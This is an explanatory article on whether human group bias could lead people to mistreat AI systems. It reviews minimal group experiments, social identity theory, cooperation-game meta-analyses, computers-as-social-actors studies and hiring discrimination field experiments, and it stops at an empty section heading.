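# Would group bias lead people to mistreat AI systems? The evidence from research on discrimination

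## What the question asks

Group bias is the tendency to treat people better or worse depending on whether they belong to your own group. It affects who gets a job, who gets help and who gets the benefit of the doubt, and psychologists have measured it among human groups for about a century. Artificial agents (robots, chatbots and AI programs that act toward people or on their behalf) now work with people, bargain with them and keep them company, so some researchers have begun to ask whether the same bias applies to machines. Economists and psychologists have no settled answer. In January, investigators at Jinan University and two other universities registered a trial, *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which opens with the question "Does human groupiness extend to machines?" Its participants play employers who choose between human workers and generative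 AI.

People can also treat a machine worse than a person for reasons unrelated to groups. Much of the difficulty in answering the question is telling those reasons apart from group bias.

### Favouritism, hostility and discrimination

A person's in-group is the group they count as their own, and an out-group is any group they do not belong to. In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better, with or without ill will toward anyone else. Out-group hostility means wanting to harm or disadvantage another group, even if doing so leaves one worse off.

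The textbook chapter *Social Categorization, Stereotyping, and Discrimination* defines prejudice as an unjustifiable negative attitude toward an out-group or its members, and discrimination as unjustified negative behaviour toward them. In *With Malice Toward None and Charity for Some*, Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) argue that discrimination does not require negative feeling. They point out that American civil rights law forbids unequal treatment "because of" race, sex, religion and so on, mostly regardless of whether the employer or landlord felt any hostility. On this wider definition, discrimination is treating individuals differently because of the group or category one places them in.

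In their example, an office manager learns that Sylvia, a subordinate, has a daughter at home with the flu who goes to school with the manager's own daughter. When Sylvia's annual review falls between "meets expectations" and "exceeds expectations", the manager rounds up, which helps Sylvia get a raise and a promotion. Robert's work is just as good, and he also missed several days, but the manager doesn't know him well or know why he was absent. He gets "meets expectations", a smaller raise and no promotion, though the manager has nothing against him. If the connection were a shared race or religion instead of a shared school, the same rounding up would keep a whole group out of senior jobs.

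People can favour their own group without being hostile to outsiders. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, supports this with data that she and Donald Campbell had gathered on 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost every group rated itself above the others on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness, but the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero. Brewer uses this to dispute the sociologist William Sumner's 1906 claim that loyalty inside a group and hatred of outsiders go together and grow from the same conditions. She thinks favouritism can still do harm, because outsiders miss out on the sympathy and trust that insiders get, and because favouritism can turn into hostility when people come to see the other group as a threat.

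Someone could give a robot less than they would give a person only because they favor people, without any hostility toward robots. A survey that finds little hatred of robots therefore does not rule out group bias, and an experiment in which people give a robot less money is not by itself evidence that they wish it harm.

### Three kinds of mistreatment

"Mistreating" a machine could mean giving it less money, credit or help than a person in the same position would get. It could mean deliberately damaging or abusing it, such as by kicking a delivery robot or insulting a chatbot. Or it could mean denying it moral standing, which is moral consideration for its own sake. Pauketat (2021), in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, explains that psychologists often picture moral standing as a circle around the beings that deserve moral consideration. Pauketat uses the word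 "substratism" for devaluing artificial entities because they are made of non-biological material, by analogy with speciesism.

If an AI system feels nothing, an unequal share does not harm it, and a player who keeps the whole pot is arguably just recognising that a program has no use for money. But when an AI acts for someone, that person can be harmed. If a woman sends an AI agent to negotiate the sale of her car, and buyers offer less because they know they are dealing with an AI, she loses money. The term "AI label penalty" covers this kind of loss. It is how much less a partner gets when others know it is an AI than it would get if it behaved the same way and they did not know.

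Abuse of an unfeeling machine can likewise harm its owner, who pays for the repair, or a remote operator who hears the insults. It may also affect people who had no part in the encounter. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, assume that nobody can offend an AI system and worry about the user's habits. They rely on an experiment by Tey and colleagues, in which 1,261 participants interacted with the same GPT-4 model, some believing it was an AI and others believing it was a human called Alex. Those who believed they had an AI partner wrote more demandingly and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Gu and colleagues say that nobody knows how long it lasts.

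Denial of moral standing works differently. On the common view that only a being that feels can be wronged, it is correct to deny standing to an unfeeling machine, even if mistreating the machine wrongs its human owner. If some machine does feel, denying it standing is probably the most serious of the three, because people who think the machine doesn't count will see no objection on its behalf to giving it less than a fair share or abusing it.

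### Two ways group bias could reach a machine

People may apply existing human divisions to machines, seeing a robot as belonging to their own team or country or to another. Häring, Kuchenbrandt and André (2014), in *Would you like to play with me?*, had 38 Germans play a card game with two robots of the same model. One was named MAIK and had a German flag and supposedly German programmers, while the other was named MALIK and had an Egyptian flag and supposedly Egyptian programmers. Both followed a fixed script. Participants attributed more mind to MAIK, with an average of 2.22 against 2.06 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference is tiny and only just reached statistical significance. Both scores are near the bottom of the scale, so participants seem to have favoured the robot presented as German without thinking that either robot had much of a mind.

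The other possibility is that people see all machines as the out-group, including robots on their own team. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* calls robots an "unprecedented and unique social group in human society" because they remain machines however human-like they become.

A robot teammate belongs to the in-group as a teammate but to the out-group as a robot, so the two biases can conflict. *Our Robots, Our Team* reviews earlier experiments that varied both whether someone was a teammate or an opponent and whether they were a human or a robot. Participants favoured teammates over opponents in both cases, but the preference was weaker for robots than for humans.

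If people sort machines by human nationality or team, they treat some machines worse and others better, and a robot's treatment changes when its flag does. This could lead people to treat a rival country's AI systems badly without any general tendency to mistreat AI. A general tendency would require people to be biased against machines for being machines, whichever side they are on.

### Computers as social actors

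The main reason to expect human group bias to extend to AI systems is a 1990s research programme called "computers are social actors", whose best-known authors are Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Youngme Moon. They claim that people unthinkingly apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another. In *The Media Equation*, the programme's founding book, Reeves and Nass argue that people do this because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, and have not had time to develop a separate response to machines. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, stress that the response is mindless. A social cue triggers it even though users do not need to believe, and would generally deny, that the computer is a person.

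The original test, from 1994, was about politeness toward computers. A computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated it on the same computer and others on an identical machine in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if the students were sparing the tutor's feelings. Each condition had only ten students.

Two years later, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) extended the programme to groups in *Can computers be teammates?*. They had 56 students rank twelve items, such as a flashlight and salt tablets, by their usefulness for surviving in the desert, and then discuss the ranking with a computer. The experimenters separately varied whether they told students that they and the computer formed the "blue team" and whether they told them that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. The shared evaluation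 had a large effect. Students who expected it felt more like a team with the computer, found its information better and friendlier, and moved their own rankings toward the computer's. The team label had no detectable effect on any measure.

Later summaries tend to omit this detail. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), for example, lists in-group favouritism toward computer teammates among the programme's findings. But the students in Nass and colleagues' experiment warmed to the computer because they had a stake in its performance. In minimal group experiments, where researchers sort people into groups on a trivial basis and watch how they divide resources, a label is supposed to be enough to produce favouritism. Nass and colleagues suggest that a label might also have failed between humans who had been told that their results were separate. Either way, the study gives only weak support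 to the idea that a group label alone leads people to apply group bias to machines.

The politeness result has also failed to replicate. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants and got an average rating of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests this is because computers that behave socially are no longer a novelty, as they were in the early 1990s. If so, people may stop treating chatbots and robots socially once they get used to them. Heyselaar concedes another possible explanation, which is that participants today may assume that two computers share their data and so could have been equally polite to both.

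A desktop computer is very different from a system that talks. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) responds to the failed replication by asking which configurations make a computer a social actor again, while *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) argues that the core assumption survives, with possible limits for desktop machines. Some direct evidence supports this assumption for newer agents. Imperial College London's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes a study in which people who saw an AI virtual agent left out of a game tended to treat it as a social being.

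The broadest comparison is a meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, which covers 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that performed equally well. Participants' social habits carried over to the agents unevenly. They relied on the agents about as much as on humans and did about as well on tasks with them, but they shared less with the agents and felt less guilt toward them or acted less morally.

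Even if it held fully, the social-actors idea would predict only one of the two forms of group bias. If people respond to a robot as they would to a person, a foreign flag on the robot should matter roughly as much as one on a person. But this doesn't predict bias against machines as a group, which requires people to notice that their partner is a machine and treat "machine" as a social category. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) suggests this could happen because people habitually sort those they deal with into social categories, and similar processes can shape their responses to AI systems as these become more human-like.

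### Explanations that compete with group bias

Bias against machines as a group could explain the sharing gap that Zhou and colleagues found. At least four other factors could also lead people to treat machines worse, and any study of the subject has to address those that apply to it.

- People may believe that machines have no feelings. Psychologists call such judgements mind attribution: how far something can feel (experience), and how far it can plan and act (agency). Pauketat reports that people tend to credit artificial entities with abilities such as memory and problem-solving, but not with emotions. Someone who shares money because others enjoy having it has no reason to share with a program. The natural check is to see whether the gap persists among people who think the machine can feel. But that check can hide some of the bias it is looking for, since group membership may itself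 lower the mind that people attribute, as it seems to have done with MALIK.

- People may expect a machine to play differently. A buyer who thinks a program will accept any offer above zero will offer it little, and would do the same to a human with that reputation. Dictator games remove this motive, because one player divides the money and the other has no say, which leaves nothing to predict. Zhou and colleagues count smaller gifts in dictator games among their examples of reduced sharing, so expectations are unlikely to be the whole story.

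- People may dislike the company that owns the machine. Someone who tips over a delivery robot may be aiming at the firm whose logo is on it. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, raised a neighbouring question, whether users respond to the computer itself or to an unseen programmer. They gave everyone the same interaction and told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The equivalent test for dislike of an owner would keep the robot and change the logo. If the treatment changes, the quarrel is with the firm.

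- People may simply be making mischief. A robot alone on a pavement is unusual and breakable, and it may react in an amusing way. A teenager who kicks it might have kicked a bin. This explanation hardly applies to sharing games, but it matters for attacks in public, where the useful comparison is with how often people damage other unattended property nearby.

The cleanest evidence for group bias would come from an experiment that changed only the machine's group. Häring and colleagues came close with two robots that followed a fixed script, although they grant that stereotypes about Germans and Egyptians may partly explain their results. No experiment can isolate bias against machines as an out-group in this way, because telling participants that the same partner is a human or a machine also changes what they believe about its feelings and how they expect it to play.

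## Laboratory experiments on human groups

In their desert-survival study, Nass and colleagues tried to make a person and a computer into a group by labeling them a team, but the label had no effect. A label is often enough to form a group among humans. The evidence comes from minimal group experiments, which the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues in Bristol introduced around 1970.

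### The minimal group procedure

According to the leading theory at the time, groups turn against each other when they compete for something only one can have, as the boys did in Muzafer Sherif's summer camp experiments. Tajfel removed the competition and nearly everything else that normally defines a group, to see whether people would still favour their own.

*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes how experimenters asked boys aged 14 and 15 to guess how many dots they had seen on a screen, or to say whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", or that he belonged to the Klee or the Kandinsky group. The boys thought their answers determined their groups, but the experimenters had assigned them at random. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri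 Tajfel, experiments*, the 64 boys in the 1970 study came from the same year and house of one school, so they knew each other to some extent. They did not know who was in which group.

Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing money between two other boys on each page. He knew only their code numbers and groups. He never gave money to himself, and the others could not find out what he had chosen. According to Lumen Learning's textbook, some pages paired two boys from his own group, some two from the other group, and some one from each.

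Tajfel, Billig and colleagues reported in 1971 that the boys in these experiments favoured their own group, although only a fairly irrelevant classification separated the two groups. The summary of Tajfel's 1970 Scientific American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, went further and suggested that merely dividing people into groups is enough to trigger discrimination.

In a 1973 experiment, Billig and Tajfel told participants that chance had decided their groups, and the participants still favoured their own group. Tajfel and Turner (1979) cite this result in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* to answer the objection that a boy in the Klee group might simply have liked people who shared his taste.

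Another objection is that participants did what they thought the experimenter wanted. If you are told that you are in group X and asked to divide money between X and Y, you may conclude that you ought to favour X. Tajfel and Turner reply that only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis when questioned afterwards, and that even they did not always act on it. They also ask why a hint should produce favouritism so much more easily than, say, an even split or a joint effort to get as much money as possible out of the experimenters. This is a fair point, but it does not remove the problem. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique, points out that the procedure prevents people from dividing things on the usual grounds, such as merit, need and past dealings, which leaves the group label as almost the only information they can use. The experiments therefore show that people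 will use a meaningless label, but not how much weight they would give it if they also knew something useful about the recipients.

### One matrix, worked through

Each page of the booklet showed a matrix, a row of paired payments from which the boy had to choose one pair. One well-known matrix has thirteen pairs. In the leftmost pair, a member of the boy's own group gets 7 points and a member of the other group gets 1. With each step to the right, the in-group member gets 1 more point and the out-group member gets 2 more, until they reach 19 and 25.

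| In-group member | Out-group member | Total | In-group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |
| 10 | 7 | 17 | +3 |
| 12 | 11 | 23 | +1 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 16 | 19 | 35 | −3 |
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |

Someone who wants the largest joint profit picks 19 points for the in-group member and 25 for the out-group member, a total of 44. Someone who cares only about how much his own group earns makes the same choice, because 19 is the most an in-group member can get. The only reason to pick 7 and 1 is to maximise the gap in favour of one's own group. That choice gives the in-group member 12 fewer points and the out-group member 24 fewer.

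Tajfel and Turner report that fairness strongly influenced people's choices, and that when people did favour their own group, they cared more about the gap between the groups than about how much their own group got. In this matrix, these two motives lead to choices between the even split and the left end, such as 12 points for one's own group and 11 for the other. A boy who chooses that pair gives up 7 points his group could have had to finish one point ahead.

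This choice does not clearly show spite, even though it gives the out-group member 14 points fewer than the right end of the row would. Every pair that gives the in-group member more than 13 gives the out-group member even more, so a boy who only wanted to keep his own side from coming second would stop at 13 and 13. Only the last step, from there to 12 and 11, requires a wish to be ahead. The boy also loses nothing himself by choosing it. Choices between two members of the same group are stronger evidence of spite. Participants chose pairs with smaller totals when both recipients belonged to the out-group than when both belonged to the in-group, although generosity to the out-group would have taken nothing from the in-group.

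A choice near the middle of one matrix could also come from someone who wasn't paying attention, so researchers present the matrix a second time with the recipients swapped. The in-group member now gets between 1 and 25, and the out-group member between 7 and 19. The right end of this version has the largest total, the most for the in-group and the largest in-group lead. The researchers count how many steps each choice lies from the right end, then subtract the swapped version's count from the original's. The resulting "pull score" here measures how strongly the wish for a lead draws people away from joint and in-group profit.

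A participant who cares only about the total picks the right-hand end both times and scores 0. One who always splits evenly is six steps from that end both times and also scores 0. One who cares only about the gap is twelve steps away in the original and none in the swapped version, and gets the maximum score of 12. A boy who picks 12 for his own group and 11 for the other in the original, then 15 for his own group and 14 for the other in the swapped version, scores 7 minus 5, or 2.

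Ramsey's *Group bias and discrimination* lists two more pull scores, which need different matrices. One measures the pull of general favouritism (profit for the in-group combined with a lead over the out-group) against that of the largest joint profit, and the other measures it against the pull of equal shares.

### Two explanations

Tajfel and Turner developed social identity theory to explain these results. They assume that people want to think well of themselves, and that part of anyone's self-image comes from the groups they belong to. People judge how good a group is by comparing it with other groups, so they want their own to come out ahead. In the booklets, the two groups could differ only in money, so the boys used money to put their own group ahead. This would explain why they accepted less money for their own group in order to get more than the other group.

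In one of Turner's experiments, participants divided money or points between themselves and one other person. They gave themselves relatively less when the other person was from their own minimal group than when that person was from the other group. So sharing an almost meaningless group with someone could offset self-interest to some extent.

Tajfel and Turner's theory predicts bias against another group only when people identify with their own group, the situation lets them compare the two groups on something they value, and the other group is a relevant one to compare with. Turner had arts and science students discuss a topic as a supposed test of verbal intelligence. The arts students, who believed that verbal intelligence was important for them, favored their own group's work more in their ratings than the science students did. If the theory extends to AI, bias should be strongest where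 people see AI as a rival at something they take pride in, and weaker where they see it as just another appliance.

Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues proposed a different explanation, bounded generalised reciprocity. On this account, people favour members of their own group because they expect favours back, and they need not care whether their group beats others. If you help one member, another may help you later, but if you get a reputation for being stingy, the others may stop helping you. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) describes the disagreement as one between preferences (how much people care about the welfare of each group's members) and beliefs (how they expect those members to behave).

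The boys who filled in Tajfel's booklets may have been reciprocating favours they expected, even though none of them could reward himself or find out who had rewarded him. Each boy would receive whatever the others allocated to him, so if he assumed that members of his own group would favour him, he might have thought it right to favour them too.

A better test is to vary whether both people know they share a group. Suppose Anna knows that Ben is in her group, but Ben doesn't know that Anna is in his. If she favours him because they share an identity, she should favour him just as much as when he knows, but if she favours him because she expects group members to look after each other, she should favour him less, because Ben has no reason to treat her as a fellow member.

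### What cooperation games say about the two explanations

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of studies in which people could give something up to benefit someone else. On average, participants cooperated more with in-group members than with out-group members, by 0.32 standard deviations (d = 0.32). If you picked at random one person facing an in-group partner and another facing an out-group partner, the first would be more cooperative about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias.

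The effect depended on what kind of game people played:

| Situation | d | Chance that the person with the in-group partner cooperates more |
|---|---|---|
| No mutual dependence, such as dictator games | 0.19 | about 55% |
| All studies together | 0.32 | about 59% |
| Mutual dependence, such as social dilemmas | 0.42 | about 62% |

In a dictator game, the dictator does not need to guess what the recipient will do, so the bias of 0.19 in these games is hard to explain by expected favours alone. Social identity theory would predict it. In a social dilemma, each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates. Players' expectations of each other matter a lot in these games, and the bias was about twice as large.

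Balliet and colleagues also found more favouritism when both players knew each other's group than when only one did, as the reciprocity account predicts. Favouritism was also stronger when players moved at the same time than when one moved after the other. This makes sense if people use group membership to guess what a partner will do, since someone who moves second has already seen it. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Still, expected cooperation seems to explain much of the favouritism in these games, while a smaller part seems to occur even without any expectation of return.

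An experiment with machines that compares two separate sets of participants would need roughly 430 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of that smaller part (d = 0.19). If a dictator game with 50 people in each condition found no group bias, that would be very weak evidence that there is none.

More recent work also supports the role of expectations and reputation. Maryland Today's *Can Children Be Partisan?* (2026) describes experiments in which children chose to join a green or an orange T-shirt group, then heard two characters, one from each group, disagree about an ambiguous picture, such as an animal that looked equally like a horse and a cow. Children tended to side with their own group's character, but the tendency disappeared when a separate set, aged 6 to 9, answered privately. Public loyalty may be partly a display for the group. However, these children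 were judging pictures rather than giving anything away, and Tajfel's boys favoured their own group even in private.

Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues (2026), in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, used a game in which neither player gains by letting down a partner who cooperates, so the only reason not to cooperate is fear that the partner won't. Participants favoured their own group, and this was associated with a higher expectation that in-group members would cooperate, as bounded generalised reciprocity predicts. But they also cooperated less with out-group members than with strangers of no stated group. The researchers had not expected this result and say no existing theory explains it. Balliet and colleagues had concluded that the bias in cooperation comes from favouring the in-group rather than treating the out-group worse. One experiment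 does not overturn a meta-analysis, but it suggests that this conclusion may not hold in every game.

### Unequal treatment without groups

Both explanations assume that people are responding to groups. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025) question this in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*. When an experimenter groups people by their dot estimates, every in-group member has also given the same kind of answer as the participant, and every out-group member has given a different kind. When a coin toss decides the groups, everyone in the participant's group has also got the same side of the coin. Fifty years of minimal group experiments had mostly varied group membership together with whether someone had the same answer or coin-toss result as the participant.

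Deschrijver and Ramsey ran seven experiments with more than 1,400 people and published their analysis plans in advance. The first four kept the dot estimates, paintings, coin tosses and money-dividing matrices of the classic experiments but left out the groups. Participants learned only that one person had made the same estimate, liked the same painting or got the same coin toss result as they had, and that another person had not. They still divided money unequally, in a pattern that Ramsey describes as qualitatively similar to the classic one. In the other three experiments, which did not use the matrices, participants made a judgement, saw whether another person's judgement matched it, and awarded that person money. They gave 43.1% more when the judgements matched than when they differed.

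The researchers suggest that people react to any mismatch as a small, unpleasant conflict. If so, discrimination would be easier to trigger than social identity theory implies, because it would need neither a group nor an identity.

But participants can think in groups even when the experimenter leaves out the word "group". Someone who learns that she got heads and a stranger got tails may, on her own, divide people into those who got heads and those who got tails. Billig and Tajfel's 1973 experiment also suggests that groups matter, because an openly random division into groups produced more discrimination than similarity between individuals did without any division. Ramsey accepts that groups and identity can matter. A difference alone is probably enough to produce some unequal treatment, and a group label can probably add to it, but how much it adds is unclear.

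A person might give an AI less because it chose differently, which is another explanation that competes with group bias. That person would then do the same to a human who chose differently. *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* used a dot-estimate version of the method and found that people favoured partners who agreed with them about equally whether the partner was an AI or a human.

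### Evidence from outside the West

*Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination* (Pechar and Kranton, 2016) reviewed four decades of minimal group studies and found that the participants were mostly white, middle-class and Western, and often students. It also found that the strength of the bias depends on the set-up. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues' summary of the review, people discriminate more when they think they chose their group, when they share a common fate with its members, or when researchers have primed them with loyalty or competition. They discriminate less after reminders of equality.

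*Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases* (Yang, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to find out whether the minimal group effect is universal. The researchers planned to recruit more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations, and to compare bias toward a minimal group with bias toward a first cousin and fellow nationals. They wanted to know how common the effect is, what makes it stronger or weaker, and whether people who show it also favour their real groups.

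Researchers often treat minimal groups as a simplified model of real ones, which is reasonable if people who favour a minimal group also favour their nation. But Yang and colleagues also consider the possibility that the two biases trade off. In a society where extended families look after their members and are hard to leave, people might care a great deal about their cousins and very little about a group an experimenter has just created. Yang and colleagues also predict that people with higher self-esteem will show more minimal group bias. Early social identity research treated favouritism as a remedy for low self-esteem, but the evidence for that was inconsistent, and several minimal group studies suggest the opposite. People may extend their good opinion of themselves to whatever group they are in.

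The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, is running the study and has not yet published final results. In the network's January newsletter, Eftekhari (2026) reported that the team had collected data from over 20,000 participants in more than 30 countries and had begun its analysis. Eftekhari's February issue announced a new round of data collection, and by the July issue the team was writing the manuscript.

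In 2025, a smaller study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup tested minimal groups in 20 countries and, as Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report, found favouritism of varying strength in all of them. An earlier comparison by Falk and colleagues found less favouritism in Japan than in the United States. The basic effect is evidently not limited to Western students, but its size in one country does not reliably predict its size in another.

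### From favouring one's own to harming others

Brewer's data from East Africa suggested that people who think highly of their own group need not dislike outsiders. Psychologists call the two attitudes "in-group love" and "out-group hate". Either attitude can lead a participant to pay an in-group member more than an out-group member, so most of the experiments so far can't distinguish between them.

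Everett and colleagues describe how researchers changed the games to separate the desire to help one's own group from the desire to hurt another. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, two groups of three play against each other, and each player has two units of money to keep or contribute. A contribution gives one unit to every member of the player's own group, including the player, and takes one unit from every member of the other group. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a contributor wants to help the in-group or hurt the out-group. A later version adds a second pool, which gives the in-group the same benefit without affecting the out-group. Players who still contribute to the original pool presumably want the other group to lose, or at least to fall behind.

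Grigoryan, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup*, used a newer game that also lets people help everybody. Each participant belonged to a group of four, faced another group of four, and had ten units to divide among four options. Every unit paid out as follows:

| Option | The participant | Each other in-group member | Each out-group member |
|---|---|---|---|
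| Keep it | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Help the in-group only | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Help the in-group and harm the out-group | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Help everyone | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Harming the out-group costs the participant no more than helping only the in-group, and it brings the in-group no extra benefit. A participant who feels even slight hostility can therefore act on it at no extra cost. In the pilot study, "overestimators" and "underestimators" kept an average of 2.9 of their ten units, spent 2.7 on helping everyone and 2.5 on helping only their own group, and put 1.9 into the harmful option.

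Grigoryan and colleagues call this a low level of hostility. The harmful option was the least popular, but 1.9 is not far below the 2.5 that each option would have received if people had spread their units at random. Some people probably chose it out of confusion. The pilot included anyone who answered at least half of six comprehension questions correctly, and a stricter standard in a later British experiment excluded 176 of 526 people. The true willingness to harm may therefore be lower than 1.9 suggests, but the data can't show that it is zero.

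Other experiments have people hand out penalties instead of rewards. People who want to hurt the out-group should be willing to give it the larger fine. Some studies find that people discriminate less when handing out fines than when handing out money, though Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues note that others find no such difference.

Hostility is easier to find between groups that exist outside the laboratory. Grigoryan and colleagues cite a study by Weisel and Böhm in which supporters of German political parties were more willing to harm the other side when the groups differed in their moral views. They also cite Parker and Janoff-Bulman, who found that people felt more negative emotions toward opponents in the abortion debate or party politics than toward fans of another sports club or students of another university. Moral disagreement may turn favouritism into hostility, but political opponents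 also have a history of conflict, and these studies can't separate the effects of the two.

Grigoryan and colleagues therefore created moral disagreement between strangers. They told some participants that their group and the other group used different criteria to judge right and wrong, and told others that the two groups had different tastes in art. In the first full experiment, with 396 people, the moral groups put more than the art groups into helping their own members (d = 0.45) and into helping everyone (d = 0.25), and less into the harmful option (d = −0.29). Participants' expectations of their own group predicted their own behaviour, which again fits bounded generalised reciprocity. Across all three experiments, Grigoryan and colleagues found no evidence that a moral difference between groups with no shared past made people more willing to harm the other group.

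## Discrimination against people outside the laboratory

The groups in Grigoryan and colleagues' experiments had existed for only a few minutes, and little depended on how their members treated each other. Outside the laboratory, group bias can determine who gets a job or a flat, and the groups often have a long history. Some of the best measurements come from hiring, where researchers can experiment on employers who don't know they are taking part.

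### Correspondence studies

In a correspondence study, researchers invent job applications and randomly give each one a name common in one ethnic group or another, so that qualifications are equally good on average across the groups. They send the applications to real vacancies and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, any difference in reply rates too large to be chance must come from how employers react to the names.

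For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) applied for entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies. They aimed for 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent each vacancy up to eight applications, in pairs a day or two apart to avoid suspicion. One application in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The applications listed local schools and relevant local work experience, and if a company required a personality test, the researchers gave answers that would pass.

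Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 applications. Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. At those rates, a Black applicant has to send about 109 applications to get as many contacts as a white applicant gets from 100. Names can also hint at social class, so the researchers compared individual first names within each race and sex. They found no clear differences in contact rates, which suggests that employers were reacting mainly to race.

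The gap varied a lot between companies. The most biased fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers could identify 23 companies as discriminating, with about one expected to be a false accusation. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the average gap between men and women was close to zero despite the discrimination at individual companies.

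Earlier American studies found larger gaps relative to the number of callbacks. Quillian, Pager and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring*, combined 24 of them and found that since 1989 white applicants had received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, white applicants received 9% more callbacks than Black applicants. Part of the difference arises because the fictitious applicants in that experiment got unusually many callbacks, and a gap of two percentage points is a smaller share of 23% than of 10%. Very large companies may also discriminate less than small ones.

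Quillian and Lee (2022), in *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities*, looked at whether discrimination has declined. They collected 90 field experiments, with 174,079 applications in total, from Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. For each comparison they calculated a discrimination ratio, the majority group's callback rate divided by the minority group's. If 30% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants get a callback, the ratio is 1.5, and a minority applicant has to send 50% more applications to get the same number of callbacks.

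Across all six countries combined, the trend in discrimination was almost exactly flat. Discrimination fell in France, from a very high level, and there was some sign of a rise in the Netherlands. Over the same decades, far fewer people endorsed openly racist beliefs in surveys, and governments passed stronger laws. Either employers' behaviour did not follow their stated attitudes, or other developments, such as a political backlash against immigration, cancelled out the improvement.

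Callbacks are only the first stage of hiring, and researchers disagree about how much discrimination happens afterwards. *Racial discrimination in employment today* (2026) quotes Quillian, Lee and Oliver, who found substantial additional discrimination between the callback and the job offer, and concluded that studies of callbacks alone seriously underestimate the total. *Immigrants and Italian labor market* cites an older comparison by Riach and Rich, in which nearly 90% of the discrimination happened at the first stage. Either way, the callback gap is probably a lower limit on total hiring discrimination, since few employers would make up for it later by favouring the minority applicants they interviewed.

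### Dislike and statistical discrimination

A correspondence study shows that employers treat applicants differently depending on their names, but it doesn't show why. Economists usually distinguish two motives. The first is taste-based discrimination, in which an employer dislikes working with members of a group or thinks that customers don't want to deal with them. The second is statistical discrimination, or judging an individual by the average of their group.

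Suppose an employer wants someone who will stay for at least a year, and believes that 70% of applicants from one group will, compared with 60% from another. She can't tell from an application who will stay, so she interviews only people from the first group. She may have nothing against the second group, but an applicant from it who would have stayed for ten years misses out on the job. Her belief may also be wrong, and then she is worse off too. Kline and colleagues point out that American employment law forbids both kinds of discrimination.

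Giving employers more information about applicants can help tell the motives apart, because it should reduce discrimination that comes from filling gaps in knowledge with group averages, but not discrimination that comes from dislike. Veit, Arnu and colleagues (2021), in *The "Big Two" in Hiring Discrimination*, tested this with 13,162 employers in five European countries by adding signs of warmth or competence to some applications. Signs of competence raised the invitation rate slightly, signs of warmth had no effect, and neither reduced ethnic discrimination. This is only weak evidence against the idea that employers were just guessing at those two traits. Anyone can claim to be friendly in a cover letter, so employers may have ignored the signals and kept relying on group averages.

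Another approach examines whether discrimination reduces profit. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that employers who turn away good workers out of dislike give up profit. Accurate statistical discrimination should not reduce profit in this way. Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at more profitable companies, as Becker's argument predicts, but profitable companies may simply be better organised. Companies that contacted applicants from a central office also had much smaller gaps, perhaps because their local managers had less discretion.

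Racial gaps were larger in industries where many jobs involve dealing with people, which fits the idea that employers give in to their customers' prejudices. Such an employer need not dislike anyone herself, because she is acting on a prediction about what her customers dislike. Dislike and prediction can therefore be hard to separate as motives, even in principle.

Police searches allow a different kind of test because their success can be measured. In the American data that Greenwald and Pettigrew discuss, police searched Black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers but found drugs, weapons or other contraband in a smaller proportion of those searches. Officers who only wanted to find contraband should have searched fewer minority drivers and more white ones. The test is imperfect because it uses average success rates, which don't isolate the drivers whom officers were only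 just willing to search, and those are the drivers who should be compared. Still, these figures are hard to explain by accurate statistical discrimination alone.

### Favouritism without hostility

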